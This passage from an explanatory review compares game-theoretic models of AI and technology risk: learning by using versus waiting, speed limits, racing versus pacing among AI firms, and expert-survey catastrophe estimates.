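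Pitsuwan's planner can't do that, because nobody in his game learns by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by using a technology and by waiting, and assume that nobody can reverse its expansion. Going slowly is then valuable because bad news may arrive before the technology has expanded far. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* finds that when regulators learn only from use, this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. If Pitsuwan's generations could learn by waiting, a planner facing permanent damage might postpone a technology that it can only reject in the present model.

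## What the model says about AI risk

Pitsuwan writes little about AI. It is one of the technologies that motivate his paper, along with biotechnology, geoengineering and nuclear power, and he gives it as an example of a field where profit-seeking firms lead the research. He suggests in a footnote that the safe technology for AI could be not advancing its capability until society learns more about the dangers. Nothing in his equations is specific to AI, and he warns in another footnote that the model can't produce numbers for policy.

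His suggestion for the safe technology doesn't fit the model well. Nobody in the game learns by waiting, so a society that stopped to learn more would wait for ever.

### The one-in-three figure

According to Pitsuwan, experts see a one-in-three chance that advanced AI "turns out to be catastrophic for humanity". He cites a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, but the one-in-three figure there covers "bad" outcomes as well as "extremely bad" ones. Pitsuwan therefore overstates how likely the experts thought a catastrophe was. The answers are also old, since Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013.

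A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked about extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, which are closer to a catastrophe in Pitsuwan's sense. The median respondent gave them a 5% chance. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

In the model, these figures correspond most closely to p, the belief that the state is bad, because people who keep using a dangerous technology will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. With s = 0.1, λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.8, the planner's threshold is 0.271 for temporary damage, so the planner would reject the technology at one in three and accept it at 5% or 9%. For permanent damage, the threshold is 0.0625, so the planner would accept the technology at the later survey's median and reject it at the mean, while the young would use it at both in every equilibrium.

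But the answer depends at least as much on s, the benefit of one use relative to the damage, and no survey measures s. If s were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the planner's threshold for permanent damage would be below 0.7%, and neither the planner nor the young would use the technology at 5%.

### When each system is a new technology

Pitsuwan's generations all face the same technology, with the same state and the same fragility, so each safe use is good evidence about the next. AI developers, however, keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of using a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, and gives the two equal weight. He also assumes that three quarters of the total danger falls in the second half of the rise in capability.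 At full speed, that half takes only the last 3 months of an 18-month period. If this is roughly right, a long safe record from the early part of the period is weak evidence about the end.

Safe uses lower the risk much less if a new system arrives in each period, a case Pitsuwan doesn't consider. Suppose each new system has the same state as the last one with probability one half, and otherwise its state is a fresh draw with a 20% chance of being bad. If the initial belief that the system is bad is 0.20, one safe use lowers the belief about the next system to 0.165, compared with 0.130 in the original game, and no run of safe uses can lower it below 0.147. Every use therefore has at least a 5.9% chance of causing a catastrophe, whereas in the original game that chance falls to 2% after three safe uses.

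This removes the planner's reason for experimenting. Each use brings a benefit of 0.1 but does expected damage of at least 0.117 to the two living generations, and the technology can no longer turn out to be safe to use forever. The planner would refuse at a belief of 0.20, however patient the society. Young people who counted only their own immediate risk would still go ahead, because they would expect to lose 0.08 and gain 0.1. So the underuse that Pitsuwan finds in patient societies depends heavily on the assumption that people can learn about tomorrow's technology from today's test.

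The fragility could also change while the state stays the same. Pitsuwan proposes a rule for this, which he leaves to future research. Each use moves λ part of the way towards 1, and each period of restraint moves it part of the way towards s:

λ′ = γλ + (1 − γ) after a use, and λ′ = γλ + (1 − γ)s after a period without one.

The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the fragility λ changes. If γ is 0.8, one use raises λ from 0.4 to 0.52, and one period of restraint lowers it to 0.34. A safe use at a belief of 0.20 would then cut the chance of a catastrophe at the next use from 0.08 to 0.068, compared with 0.052 if λ stayed at 0.4. Restraint would have some value even though nobody learned from it, because the technology would be less dangerous when people used it again.

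In Pitsuwan's two-period appendix, changing fragility brings back preemption and caution. As a result, if people expect AI safety research to make later systems less fragile, they may also expect their successors to use those systems whatever happens, which can lead the present generation to use the more fragile system first.

### Warnings short of catastrophe

In Pitsuwan's game, using the technology either causes a catastrophe or gives no sign of danger. Real technologies also produce near misses and small accidents, and adding these to the game makes people more willing to risk using the technology.

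Suppose that in the bad state, half of the uses that cause no catastrophe produce an unmistakable warning, which never occurs in the good state. In 20 bad worlds, the first use then causes a catastrophe in 8, a warning in 6, and neither in 6. A first use with neither is now stronger evidence of safety, and lowers the belief that the state is bad from 0.20 to 0.070. If people stop at the first warning, about 57% of bad worlds end in catastrophe, instead of nearly all. At a δ of 0.8, the planner's threshold rises from 0.271 to 0.352.

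The highest equilibrium threshold rises further, from 0.368 to 0.568. The young now have a second reason to preempt, because their use of the technology might produce a warning that stops the next generation from using it, which would protect today's young in old age. These results are not in Pitsuwan's paper, and they assume that everyone recognises a warning and acts on it.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competitors in AI would not act on it. In his model two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AI is safe, wins a prize V. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. Writing π for the probability that it is safe, and assuming that the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

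πV − (1 − π)D − I for the leader, and −(1 − π)D for the follower.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Each player wants to deploy first once V is above I/π, however large D is. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that made people expect a larger D, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the leader liable or by sharing the prize. It could even speed up the race, because players who each believe that their own AI is safer than their rival's have an extra reason to go first, and that reason grows with D.

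D cancels because Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now at the same risk. A player who expected the rival to hold back would compare deploying with nobody deploying, and D would count in full. A warning could also change people's estimate of π, and in Tan's formula halving π doubles the value at which the players deploy. His argument therefore applies to news that a disaster would be worse than people thought, but news that a disaster is more likely would delay deployment.

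In Pitsuwan's game, the young avoid some of the danger by not using the technology, even if they are sure that their successors would use it, because the next generation's use comes later and is a separate risk. They therefore hold back if they think the technology is likely enough to be dangerous.

### Learning by waiting

Koh and Sanguanmoo model the kind of pause that Pitsuwan's footnote describes, in which people learn about a technology as time passes. In each period a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. Scaling up benefits society if the technology is good and harms society if it's bad. The firm gives the benefits more weight, relative to the harms, than society does. It may also know more than the regulator, who can't tell how much more the firm knows or exactly what it wants.

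The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information up to that point. The firm may go slower than that but not faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including a tax, guarantees society a better worst-case result than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can beat the regulator's own plan. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go slower than the cap, for example because it sees a good chance that bad news is coming. Society cares more about the harms than the firm does, so a delay that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would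 have no reason to abandon later.

Learning by waiting would change the decision of Pitsuwan's planner as well. With permanent damage, a δ of 0.8 and a belief of 0.05 (the median in the 2024 survey), the planner in the original game goes ahead and expects a total gain of 0.10. If outside research had a one-in-five chance of revealing the true state each period, whether or not anyone used the technology, going ahead at once would be worth 0.16, because people might discover the danger in time to stop. Waiting until the research succeeded would be worth 0.21, so the planner would wait.

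The young in Pitsuwan's game would not wait for a discovery in the next period, because they can benefit from the technology only while they are young. They are sometimes too cautious, unlike the firm in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, which is always at least as eager as society. A speed limit would not correct this, because it could hold the young back but could not make them go faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. Pitsuwan's generations reason the same way after several safe uses. The reasoning is weak in both cases because a dangerous technology can also be used several times without a catastrophe, and a safe record is weaker evidence if each system differs from the last.

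### Rivals that move at the same time

AI firms don't take turns a generation apart. They work at the same time, watch one another and can change course within months.

One could keep Pitsuwan's game but shorten the periods. If a period lasts six months, discounting at 3% a year makes δ about 0.985. The planner's threshold is then 0.80 if the damage lasts for one period and 0.049 if it is permanent. Every equilibrium is too cautious in the first case and too reckless in the second, so whether players take too little or too much risk depends on how long the damage lasts. But even with short periods, each player moves once and then only suffers the consequences of what others do, whereas an AI firm that releases a system safely can expect to profit from the next one too.

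In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking rivals operating at the same time would slow AI development without a government forcing them to. Their paper followed a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for a slowdown to let safety research and institutions catch up.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below this threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time, with a probability that depends on how far above it the firm is. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability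 and falls at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

The firms can race, developing at full speed whatever happens, or pace, which in the simplest case means that both stay exactly at the safety threshold and advance with it. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard". This is the constant rate of disaster at which a race starting at the safety threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing rate.

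One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, that extra growth is worth the danger, and lasting restraint is impossible because either firm would do better to race. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, or 1, because it also falls behind. It would slow down alone only if the effective hazard were above 1, and both firms racing is then no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both pace.

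Pitsuwan's threshold equilibria divide in the same way.

| Danger | Pitsuwan: belief, with δ = 0.8 | Fudenberg and Koh: effective hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 0.169, every generation uses the technology | below 0.5, only racing |
| Intermediate | from 0.169 to 0.368, use or abstention | from 0.5 to 1, racing or pacing |
| High | above 0.368, nobody uses it | above 1, only pacing |

In both models, the outcome in the middle range depends on expectations. Fudenberg and Koh's firms would both prefer to pace in that range, but neither can bring this about alone. In their example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

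However, the reasons for going ahead and for holding back differ between the two models. The young in Pitsuwan's model use the technology preemptively because a catastrophe now would stop their successors from causing one later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms race to grow and to keep their lead, and they gain nothing from a disaster. Pitsuwan's young hold back when they fear that success would embolden the next generation, whereas a firm can hold back because it expects that racing would lead its rival to stop pacing. Greater patience widens the range of equilibria in both directions in Pitsuwan's model, but it favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's.

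The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know how dangerous each level of capability is, so nobody needs to experiment to find out. That model therefore has no counterpart to Pitsuwan's planner, who wants a risky test for the sake of later generations.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in both models. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose progress stays hidden for a fixed time before they deploy it. If g is 0.5, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. For intermediate hazards, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking what firms build internally. In Pitsuwan's game, a cautious generation would no longer have a reason to hold back if it could use the technology without its successors knowing.

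Gan models a race between three labs, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the labs follow a common rule on how much computing power they may devote to making AI more capable, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the race takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds, much as Pitsuwan's young ignore the harm to the old, and each also wants to win a commercial prize. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three follow it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but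 sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

The 75% is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is far above the medians of 5% to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. He argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed race. If the figure were 25%, the common rule would still lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. But if it were below about 12%, no value for the advantage of arriving early would make his labs race as fast as he assumes.

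Pitsuwan's model centres on uncertainty that people can resolve only by taking the risk, which Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's both leave out. The two lines of work seem to have developed separately. Fudenberg and Koh list Bolton and Harris's games of experimentation among those closest to their own model, but they don't cite Pitsuwan. Neither does Tan, nor do Koh and Sanguanmoo.
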